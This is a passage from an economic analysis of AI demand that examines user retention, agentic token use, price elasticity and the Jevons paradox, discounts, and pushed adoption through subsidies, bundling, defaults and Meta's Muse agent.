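Another approach is to look at who keeps using a new model. If a model can do something no earlier model could, the people who needed that capability should stay. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, looked for this pattern in records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. The study grouped each leading model's users by the month they started and counted how many were active in later months.

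Most groups of users who started with a model in the same month shrank fast, but a few early groups, which the study calls foundational cohorts, lasted much longer. About 40% of the people who started using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no such cohort, and their users left at about the same rate whenever they had started.

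Aubakirova and colleagues explain the pattern with the story of Cinderella's slipper. Customers have valuable jobs that no model can yet do, and they test each new model on those jobs. The first model that succeeds keeps these customers, its foundational cohort, because they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. On this account, a model without such a cohort did not solve any problem that earlier models couldn't.

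If the explanation is right, new capabilities do lead to new uses, and most of the demand is latent, because the jobs existed before a model could do them. But the researchers had records of when people used a model and how many tokens they used, not of what they asked for. They inferred that a model had solved a new problem because customers stayed, then used that inference to explain why customers stayed, which is circular. To test the explanation, someone would have to give the same jobs to older models and see whether they fail.

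There are also simpler explanations. The first people to try a product are often the keenest, and ChatGPT's earliest users sent more messages than later ones. Customers who came to Claude 4 Sonnet in September had more alternatives than those who came in May. And a person who stops using a model may have moved the same work to its successor, in which case the use has lasted even though her departure lowers the older model's retention figure.

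### Agents and the tokens they use

API keys classified as agentic accounted for 79% of tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, and overtook those classified as human in early February. An API key is the code that identifies a customer's software. OpenRouter scores each key's behaviour out of 1 using seven signals, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. Keys that score at least 0.5 count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. The label describes only a pattern of requests, so a person may still be supervising an agentic key closely.

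In October the two kinds of key behaved very differently.

| October 2026 | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that used a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

Agentic keys made only 21% of requests in November. If every request had been the same length, their share of tokens would also have been 21%, so most of the gap between 21% and 79% reflects the length of their requests. Nearly all of that length is input. In October, input made up 99% of the agentic keys' tokens, which leaves about 860 tokens of output, or some 650 words, in an average request.

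Agents read so much because the software usually sends the record of the job so far back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of results. It reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second, and so on, which over *n* steps comes to

5,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Twenty steps take 290,000 tokens and forty take 980,000, so an agent that checks its work more carefully, or gets lost halfway, can use more than three times as many tokens on the same job. Suppliers can store the repeated text and charge less for it, which is one reason spending on OpenRouter grew far more slowly than token use. The repeated text still counts in full towards the token total.

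Requests are no better as a measure of new uses. An agentic conversation has many more turns than a human one, so agentic keys would account for an even smaller share of conversations than of requests. Yet one agentic conversation might produce a working program, while a human one might only check how a name is spelled. Message counts can mislead in the opposite direction from token counts. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, compared blog posts and articles made in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products with those made in Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026). The median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. A writer who switches to Claude Code to produce the same blog post sends fewer messages and may use more tokens.

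Sorting conversations by what they produce avoids some of this trouble. When Anthropic did this for chat and Cowork, the most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Much of the demand also follows routines older than AI, such as filing taxes and cooking dinner. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and requests for recipes peak at about six in the evening. Some people may be cooking dishes they would never have tried without Claude, but we cannot identify them from a list of recipe requests.

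### Work that nobody would have done

The most serious objection to using logs as evidence of new demand is that they record what people did with AI, not what they would have done without it. A translated letter looks the same in the log whether the user would otherwise have hired a translator, asked a bilingual cousin or sent no letter. Researchers can study the difference by asking people what they would have done, following them as they adopt a tool, or giving the tool to some people at random.

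In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions (Anthropic, 2025). On average, the staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. They mentioned data dashboards, documentation, tests, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. They also said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so by their estimates the additional work was roughly a sixth of everything they did.

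The figure is imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what share of the work "wouldn't have happened otherwise" and offered five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, as it did for a question in a later survey, then someone who meant zero counted as 10%, and the staff's true average could be anywhere between 17% and 37%. The answers were not anonymous, and people who liked Claude may have been more likely to respond. The respondents also worked for the company that makes Claude, and had early access to it and the skill to use it well. Most firms would probably have reported a lower share at the time, though the models have improved a great deal since.

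The question usefully specified work that *no one* would have done, whereas other surveys ask about the individual. In the Economic Index survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 82% said that AI had widened the scope of their work. When a database engineer uses Claude to build a web page, the work is new to her, but a colleague who builds web pages for a living might otherwise have done it. In the same survey, 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought, which is clearly substitution.

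Much of the extra work at Anthropic met wants that the staff already had. Anthropic classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that people would normally leave alone. An engineer who has been annoyed by a badly organised file for two years, for example, has a latent demand for someone to tidy it. Software teams could check whether demand existed before the agents better than most, because they keep dated lists of faults and requests. If agents are mainly clearing low-priority items from those lists, they are meeting existing demand. Work that appears on no list would be better evidence that the capability created the demand.

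A later study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), followed employees as they took up new tools and found that the same person produced more after adopting them. By August 2026, the agents that staff ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters added much more code afterwards, and the company later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's.

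Following the same people over time rules out the possibility that adopters were more productive all along. But it doesn't account for when they adopted, and the researchers acknowledge that this timing was not random. An engineer might start using agents in the week she begins a large project, and she would have written more code that month anyway. More code also doesn't necessarily mean new kinds of work.

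Some of the new work consists of keeping up with the agents. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded with "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of agents, and its share rose from 10% to 22%. Nobody would have done this work without AI, so it would pass the test in the 2025 survey. But it is overhead from using agents, and counting it as a new use would overstate what people gain.

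Random assignment deals with the question of timing. In the trial that bears most directly on new tasks, published in 2025, Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly given Microsoft's Copilot for six months. Those who used it spent less time on email, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks. A study of programmers did find a change. GitHub had given its own Copilot free to people who ran the most popular open-source projects, so Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues could compare those just above the popularity cut-off with those just below it. People who got the tool spent more of their time coding and less on managing projects, and they did more exploratory work.

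Both tools were far weaker than the agents of 2026, so the null result for office workers is weak evidence about what people do with an agent that can finish a day's work. A trial that gives a tool to scattered individuals also can't reveal uses that require a whole department to change how it works, and these may be the important ones. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. They also described reduced hiring, which suggests that AI does some work in these companies that a new employee would have done. Measuring how much of AI's work is new would require a trial that gives agents to whole teams at random and records what each team had planned to do before the agents arrived.

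## Price cuts and the growth of AI use

If AI gets cheaper, people may use more of it even when it can do nothing new. Investors and AI companies often call this the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases total consumption. AI got much cheaper in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". By the autumn, two of the most detailed public records of business use showed the number of tokens still rising fast while spending barely rose.

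### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He argued that better engines would increase coal use, while some of his contemporaries expected them to make the coal last longer. An engine that needs less coal makes steam power cheaper, so more mines and mills use it, and the country burns more coal than before. His best example was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmasters cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, but the industry's total coal use rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew about thirtyfold.

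Britain also built its railways in those decades. Some of the extra iron would have sold even at the old price, so we can't tell from the Scottish figures how much of the growth came from efficiency. Most of the evidence on AI prices has the same weakness.

### Use, spending and computing

Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. In logarithms, which suit large changes, it is

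elasticity = −(change in ln use) ÷ (change in ln price).

Calculating elasticity with logarithms gives a different result from using plain percentages. If the price of bread halves and a customer buys twice as many loaves, her bill stays the same and her elasticity is 1. Dividing the plain percentages, a 100% rise by a 50% fall, would give 2. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz mixes the two methods in an example of this kind. He gives the customer who buys twice as many loaves an elasticity of 1, which matches the logarithmic method, but uses plain percentages to give one who buys only 25% more an elasticity of 0.5, where logarithms give 0.32. The slip is harmless for bread, but the choice of method can change the answer tenfold when a token price has fallen 90%.

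Three different things can rise after a price cut, and each has its own condition:

- Use rises if the elasticity is above zero.
- Spending rises only if the elasticity is above one.
- Total computing rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the one by which computing per token shrinks.

Suppose the price of a token halves.

| Elasticity | Use | Spending | Computing, if each token needs half as much | Computing, if each token needs as much as before |
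|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 0.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |

Spending and computing change in proportion only when the price per token falls by the same proportion as the computing behind each token. If a developer halves its price by accepting a smaller profit, any extra use means more computing. Jevons was writing about coal, which corresponds to the computing columns. Investors care about spending. The usage figures that companies like to announce concern only the "use" column, where the condition is so weak that almost any product meets it.

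### Estimates from rival hosts

To measure an elasticity, researchers need prices that change for reasons unrelated to demand, but most AI developers set a price at launch and leave it alone. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices and daily use from OpenRouter's website. They found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and some models had more than 20 hosts, charging different prices for the same weights.

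The researchers used those differences to estimate how a host's token volume varied with its price, controlling for its speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepted. Each of their 32,539 observations covered one host, one model and one day. Comparing everything on sale on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. Also controlling for each host's usual popularity and each model's daily ups and downs gave 1.11.

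An elasticity of 1.11 means that a host that cuts its price by 10% can expect to sell about 12% more tokens and earn very slightly more revenue. The standard error is 0.22, so the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, and if it is below 1, a price cut would lower revenue.

The 12% gain, even if exact, applies to a single host, and some of it comes from customers who switched from another host running the same model. If every host cut its price by 10%, none would gain tokens from such switching. Market-wide elasticity must therefore be smaller over the same period, which is why Demirer and colleagues count their result as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox. Part of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheap hosts when customers let it choose.

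Over longer periods, the estimate could instead understate how much demand responds to price. A firm that sees the price of tokens fall in March may need until the following year to decide on a project, find the staff and build it. Daily price differences between hosts can't capture that delayed response, and the researchers say their estimate doesn't rule it out. The estimate also excludes closed models, which received most of the spending. The abstract of the later version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, keeps the findings on entry, prices and turnover but no longer mentions elasticities.

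Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, included closed models by grouping each company's models into flagship, balanced and value ranges. The average price of a range varies enough to study, partly because customers switch between the models in it. From 27 weeks of data ending in February 2026, Lisk estimated an average elasticity of 0.78, which would mean that a company loses revenue when it cuts the price of a range.

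The estimate of 0.78 depends heavily on Lisk's assumption that OpenRouter carried half of the relevant market. When he assumed two-thirds instead, the elasticity rose to 1.10. Basic economics also gives a reason to doubt the lower figure. A seller with an elasticity below one could raise its price, take in more money and serve fewer tokens, so a company that wanted profit now would already have done so. However, AI developers may be giving up revenue today to win customers, which would make 0.78 less surprising.

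Lisk's other result is more stable. When one range of models became more expensive, customers switched to models of the same type (open-weight or closed) about 15 times as readily as to models of the other type. A price war among open-weight models might therefore have little effect on demand for closed ones, at least over a few months.

### The GPT-5.6 discount

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August, customers who bought Terra or Luna through OpenRouter paid half price. Sol stayed at full price, so it could serve as a comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared average daily tokens during the discount with the average from 8 to 26 July.

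Three days into the offer, OpenAI also cut its ordinary prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. With the half-price offer included, the price of a million input tokens on Luna fell from $1 to 10 cents. The last two rows of the table are calculated as if the lower prices had applied from the first day, and on the assumption that the mix of input and output stayed the same.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
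|---|---|---|---|
| Price from 30 July, compared with launch | 90% lower | 60% lower | unchanged |
| Daily tokens | 13.8 times | 5.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Implied spending | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Apparent elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 | – |

When all the price cuts are included, Luna's 13.8-fold rise in use corresponds to an elasticity barely above one, so it is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox than the size of the rise suggests. Counting only the half-price offer would give elasticities of 3.8 for Luna and 2.5 for Terra.

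Computing use probably rose by more than spending. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI presented its ordinary price cuts as passing on efficiency gains that GPT-5.6 had helped to find. If the whole 80% cut on Luna reflected lower running costs, each token needed a fifth as much computing as before, and 13.8 times as many tokens needed about 2.8 times as much in total. The half-price offer did not reduce the computing needed per token. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds another likely motive for the cuts, pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

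Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. That doesn't necessarily mean rivals lost customers, because total use can grow while their share falls. If total use of the platform had grown by 10%, rival models would have handled about 4% more tokens despite losing those 5.3 points. Use of most rival models did grow a little, though use of Anthropic's declined.

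Another kind of diversion can't be seen in OpenRouter's records. A firm already buying Luna directly from OpenAI could have switched to OpenRouter to get the same model at half the price. All of its tokens there would count as growth, although the firm was doing nothing new with them.

The timing is also a problem, because the models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the offer began, and use of a new model often climbs for a while as customers test it. Sol launched on the same day and its use stayed nearly flat, which is good evidence that launch excitement doesn't explain a 13.8-fold rise. But the comparison is imperfect, because customers who want the most capable model may adopt it on a different schedule from those who want the cheapest, and some people who would have chosen Sol may have chosen the discounted Terra instead.

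Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the offer, about 32% were still using them in the six days afterwards, and 18% were using them at least as heavily as before. But total daily use of the two models was 1.38 times as high as during the offer, because some very large customers stayed. In a thread on the results, OpenRouter also attributed much of the increase to "whales". After the offer ended, Luna's price remained below its July level, at 80% less than at launch, so customers who stayed kept most of the discount.

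On 17 August Sol got a half-price offer of its own and its use jumped at once, so price very likely caused much of the earlier jump too. The episode is strong evidence that customers choose among models by price, but weak evidence about how much more AI they would use if every model became cheaper.

### An elasticity from the 2026 totals

Totals for the whole platform avoid the problem of customers switching between its models. From early January to late November 2026, OpenRouter reports, paid tokens grew 52-fold, the average price per token fell 84%, and spending grew 8.4-fold. These give an elasticity of

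ln 52 ÷ −ln 0.16 = 3.95 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 2.2.

If that were the true elasticity, price cuts would pay for themselves many times over, but the calculation assumes that only price affected use. In 2026 the demand curve also shifted, as models became able to work for hours as agents, new customers arrived, and open-weight models became good enough for jobs that only closed models could do the year before.

Let *A* stand for everything other than price that affects use. Then use = *A* × price^(−*e*), where *e* is the true elasticity, and

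apparent elasticity = *e* + (change in ln *A*) ÷ −(change in ln price).

Any growth in *A* while prices fall makes the apparent elasticity higher than the true one. Very different combinations of growth in *A* and true elasticity would produce the same 52-fold rise.

| True elasticity | Growth due to the lower price | Growth due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 8.3 times |
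| 1.5 | 16 times | 3.3 times |
| 2.2 | 52 times | none |

If the true elasticity is near one, as the estimates from rival hosts suggest, the lower price multiplied token use about sixfold and added nothing to spending. All of the 8.4-fold rise in spending would then have come from other causes, including new capability.

The average price is also a poor measure of price cuts, because it can fall when no seller has cut prices. Open-weight models went from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026, while closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. On average, then, a closed-model token cost about eight times as much as an open-weight one. If that ratio had held all year, the shift towards open-weight models would by itself have halved the average price.

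Agents lower the average price per token in another way, because much of what they read is stored text, which costs less. On OpenRouter, a fresh input token costs nearly eight times as much as a stored one. For example, a job that reads 100,000 fresh tokens at $1 per million costs 10 cents. If the customer gives the job to an agent that reads the same 100,000 tokens and then 900,000 stored ones at 12.5 cents per million, the bill rises to about 21 cents. Token use rises tenfold and the average price per token falls 79%. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.5 for those figures, even though no listed price has changed.

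Something like this happened on a large scale. Agents' requests were 11 times as long as people's in December 2025 and 24 times as long by the following October. For accounts that behaved like agents, the average price paid per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to $0.12 in the week of 9 November. For accounts that behaved like people, it halved, from $0.82 to $0.41.

Tunguz gives even higher elasticities, 6.8 for OpenRouter and 4.3 for customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The Ramp figure combines an 11.1-fold rise in tokens with a 43% fall in price. But Ramp's customers spent only 4.7 times as much, which implies that the price per token fell by 58% (4.7 divided by 11.1 is 0.42) and that the elasticity was 2.8. The listed price and the price implied by spending evidently measure different things. It would be rash to forecast revenue from either elasticity,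 because both come from the same records and neither separates the effect of price from that of everything else.

Tunguz's evidence from Anthropic has the same gap. He notes that the company's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132% when its model Opus 4.5 cut the cost of a task in November 2025, and infers an elasticity well above one. But Opus 4.5 was also better than the model it replaced, so while the lower cost surely attracted some customers, others came for work the earlier model couldn't do.

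### Spending levels off

Ramp's customers kept using more tokens in August and September 2026, but their spending on tokens held flat. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said this was the first time Ramp had seen this happen. Ramp's index of the prices businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen 48% from its February peak. A broader index from the data firm Silicon Data had fallen 54% since late May, to less than $1 per million tokens.

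OpenRouter asked in a November post, *Is Jevons Paradox Holding?*, whether cheaper tokens were still bringing in more money. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 39% in the latest four weeks compared with the previous four, while spending was roughly flat. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November.

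The measure could have fallen even if customers were as sensitive to price as before. It doesn't separate price from other causes of growth, and those causes distort it most when prices are moving slowly, because the formula divides their effect by the price change. In the spring, agents were spreading fast, while Silicon Data's index didn't peak until late May. Once prices began to fall quickly, the same growth from agents would have produced a much lower figure. The 5.5 was probably never a good estimate of price sensitivity, and the later readings may be closer to the truth because falling prices accounted for more of the growth.

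The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from the same post in *Chart of the Day*, taking it to mean that elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". But tokens rose 39% while spending stayed flat, so the average price fell 28% and the apparent elasticity was one. If elasticity had been zero, use would not have responded to the lower price, and spending would have fallen as much as the price did. Price cuts stop raising spending when elasticity falls to one, but Kedrosky treated zero, the point at which use stops responding, as that threshold.

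Fixed budgets would produce this result. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, imagines a bank's head of operations with $2 million for AI contract review. The vendor cuts its price tenfold, and the bank reviews ten times as many contracts but still spends $2 million. She would have trouble persuading the finance chief to increase the budget for a product because its price had fallen. If many customers are in her position, the elasticity will be close to one until they set their next budgets. Spending could then rise if the extra reviews proved valuable, or fall if the bank had run out of contracts worth reviewing.

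Customers also found ways to pay less. Steve Hou of Silicon Data told Phillips that companies were sending work to open-weight models when those were good enough, and he called this the end of "token maxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible. Kharazian said that businesses switch providers fairly readily, moving billions of dollars when a new model comes out.

Neither record covers the whole market. OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and purchases made directly from developers. Ramp's leave out large contracts and sales through cloud companies, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, as Tunguz points out. Anthropic's total revenue still rose about 45% from the second quarter to the third. That is compatible with flat spending in August and September if the growth came early in the summer, or if it came from large customers that don't pay by company card.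 Spending on OpenRouter rose from 7.6 times its January level in the week of 16 November to 8.4 times by late November, so even there the pause may have been short.

Demand for computing has not levelled off. Rents for the specialised chips that run AI rose 48% over the past year, according to Tunguz, and the cloud company CoreWeave was charging customers 30 to 50% more when they renewed their leases. If efficiency had grown faster than use, chips should have sat idle and become cheaper. Developers also rent chips to train new models, so rents don't depend only on customers' use. Still, falling token prices and rising chip rents are what one would expect if use were growing faster than efficiency, as Jevons claimed happened with coal.

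### Cheaper answers and a dearer frontier

"The price of AI" can mean two different prices, which are moving in opposite directions. The price of a given level of capability is falling quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, became about a thousand times cheaper in two years. Dubach cites MIT researchers who estimate that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and an Epoch AI estimate of about thirteenfold for the cost of a task at fixed performance.

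The cost of using the best model is rising. The same MIT researchers found that running frontier models on benchmarks gets three to 18 times more expensive each year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Dubach gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which at its highest effort setting needed 218 million output tokens to complete one company's set of tests, nearly three times as many as the median model. Each task cost roughly $10. At its low-effort setting, Opus 5.5 needed about a tenth as many tokens as at its highest.

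When prices fall, customers can therefore pay less for the work they already do, or pay about the same for better work. In 2025 they mostly chose better work. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid stayed around $1 per million input tokens all year, while the capability of the typical model in use rose by nearly half on the index they used. In 2026 customers moved towards paying less for the same work, and the average price dropped.

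Customers' choice of model depends on the job. In late 2025 OpenRouter's customers used their most capable models for programming and their least capable for translation. They paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). Once a cheap model translates well, customers have little reason to pay for a frontier model, and further price cuts can increase use only by bringing in more text to translate.

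When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash that year, a fast, cheap model well short of the frontier, no leading rival lost much use, and total use grew. In these two cases, the better model seems to have mostly replaced its predecessor, while the cheaper one seems to have brought in new use. But Demirer and colleagues looked at only 20 days on either side of each launch, which is too short to show whether people later found new work for the better model.

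Dubach reports that open-weight models handle 19% of large firms' tokens but receive 4% of their spending, and infers that spending has followed the most capable models. If so, a developer that needs revenue to grow can't rely on selling last year's capability more cheaply, since cutting prices would raise revenue only slightly even if the price elasticity of demand were a little above one. It has more to gain from releasing a better model, for which customers will pay a higher price, even though each release makes its older models worth less.

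Dubach also compares volumes with prices. Google's monthly tokens across all its products rose 330-fold between May 2024 and May 2026, about 49-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. Tokens sold through Google's API grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Dubach acknowledges that Google doesn't sell its tokens at the price of a fixed capability. Revenue may therefore have grown, even though comparing these figures with the five- to thirteenfold fall in that price suggests it was flat or shrinking. A customer who moves to a better model each year doesn't get the thirteenfold price cut.

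### Software built for cheap tokens

The best argument that demand is highly elastic in the long run is that cheaper tokens change what developers build. At a cent per reading, a firm will have a model read every invoice once. If the price falls far enough, an engineer can have the model also look up the supplier, compare past orders, draft a query and check its own work, calling the model hundreds of times. Dubach, who doubts that cheaper tokens will pay for the industry's data centres, treats this as the main counterargument, and cites a theory paper in which such redesigns make demand grow faster than prices fall.

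Suppose that checking an invoice thoroughly is worth $1 to the firm and takes 200 calls. At a cent a call, the thorough check costs $2, so the firm uses a simpler check that takes one call. After a tenfold price cut, the thorough check costs 20 cents, and the firm switches to it. Its elasticity over that price cut is ln 200 ÷ ln 10, or about 2.3, and its spending per invoice rises from 1 cent to 20 cents, even though it is processing the same invoices. The next tenfold cut might add no calls, and spending per invoice would then fall to 2 cents, unless someone had come up with a design that used even more calls.

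Total tokens are the number of jobs multiplied by the tokens each job takes, so in logarithms the two responses simply add up:

elasticity of tokens = elasticity of jobs + elasticity of tokens per job.

The bank in Dubach's example responds to lower prices only by running more jobs, and the firm with the invoices responds only by using more tokens per job. Short-run estimates mostly miss increases in tokens per job, because a firm doesn't rebuild its software when a host drops its price for a week or offers a 19-day discount. If redesign is common, the elasticity over two or three years could be well above one even though every careful short-run estimate is close to one.

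OpenRouter's figures for agents show that requests have become longer, but they can't show whether price caused it. In 2023, developers didn't give agents hundreds of steps, partly because it would have been expensive and partly because the models of the time lost track after a few. The cost then fell over the same period that models got better at keeping track of long tasks.

Cost-cutting works against redesign. The engineer who builds the 200-call check can later send the easy invoices to a small model, store the repeated text, and stop the agent once its confidence in the answer is high enough. Each step saves money and keeps most of the benefit, and a firm has more reason to take such steps once tokens become a large expense. OpenRouter suggests this may be why spending has lagged behind use since October.

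A developer could test the redesign argument by lowering the price of one model for a random group of business customers and promising to keep it there for a year. The developer would leave the model unchanged to rule out the effect of better capability, and the promise would make a redesign worth the engineers' time. It would count both the jobs customers finish and the tokens each job takes. If the customers who got the lower price were spending more than the others at the end of the year, their elasticity would be above one even without a new model.

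## Use that is pushed, and capability that goes unused

Sellers and employers cause some of the growth in AI use, so lower prices and better models don't explain all of it. If a phone company gives its customers a free year of a chatbot, or a manager orders her staff to ask one 200 questions a month, use rises whether or not anybody wanted the product. This pushed use is one of the two main objections to the idea that capability alone creates demand. The other is that people and firms leave much of what AI can already do unused. If capability were enough, sellers would have little need to push their products, and most firms would have adopted AI by now.

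### Subsidies, bundles and defaults

Unlike most free software, which costs its maker almost nothing for each extra user, a chatbot requires computing that its maker pays for with every answer, so a free tier is a subsidy. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and their use shows only that they think an answer is worth the trouble of asking. Use after a subsidy ends is better evidence of demand. For example, about a third of OpenRouter's customers for the discounted GPT-5.6 models were still using them in the days after the half-price offer ended.

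Bundling can make people pay for AI they didn't choose. In January 2025 Microsoft added its assistant Copilot to the home versions of Microsoft 365, its office software, and raised the price. That October the Australian competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to those who switched to the cheaper plan. Business customers, by contrast, had to buy the full Copilot separately, at a list price of $30 per person per month. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3% of its roughly 450 million business subscriptions.

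Search engines push AI use further, since users don't have to buy anything or open a new app. Google places an AI summary above many of its results. When the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, 18% of their Google searches produced one. Anyone who reads one has used a language model without deciding to, and the tokens used to generate it count towards the totals that Google announces.

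Default settings also affect which capabilities people use. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, mostly had to pick it from a menu. OpenAI then began choosing the model automatically. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Four months later, OpenAI dropped automatic selection for free users. Wired reported that many of them disliked the longer wait and that the feature had reduced daily use.

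A push can also introduce people to something they like. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% preferred to keep using Bing after the payments ended. In another part of the experiment, the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, and many never changed it back, apparently through inattention. So some people who keep using a product after a push have come to like it, while others just haven't got round to leaving. A researcher could distinguish the two groups by asking people to make an active choice.

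### Muse and Meta's reach

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can reach more people with a new product than almost any other company. On 8 September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up within about six weeks, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them use it every day. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Most people pay nothing for the agent itself.

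An average of 3.64 billion people worldwide use Meta's apps each day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), and no start-up could advertise to so many at so little cost. But 10 million is only about 2.6% of the population of the two countries, so most people Meta could reach did not take up the offer.

Meta's reach can bring a product many users even if the product itself does little to attract them. In July 2023 Meta launched Threads, a rival to Twitter that people could join with their Instagram accounts, and 100 million signed up in five days. Within weeks Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that more than half of those users had stopped using it, though Threads later recovered. Zuckerberg has said Muse started at more than twice the level of Threads, but he can't have meant total sign-ups.

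The assistant Meta AI is a closer comparison. Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month, mostly inside apps they already had. Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* (2025) reports that Meta launched the separate Meta AI app by renaming an app that people needed to set up its smart glasses and that already had 2.5 million downloads. The renamed app added an estimated 788,000 downloads in five days. *Meta AI App Jumps from No. 57 to No. 5* reports that the app later made that climb among free apps in the American App Store within days of Meta releasing a new model, Muse Spark. Meta's reach was the same before and after the release, so the better model, or the publicity around it, must explain most of the jump. But a chart position reflects recent downloads, not how many people keep using an app.

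*Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Muse app passed 5 million downloads in its first 22 days, which only 23 apps had ever done. At around the same time, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way. The difference suggests that about a million people a week used Muse without giving it an instruction. Some of them may have been reading its suggestions, since Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that "suggests ideas" unprompted. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, so it will earn more if Muse suggests more purchases, much as an obstetrician may earn more by recommending a caesarean.

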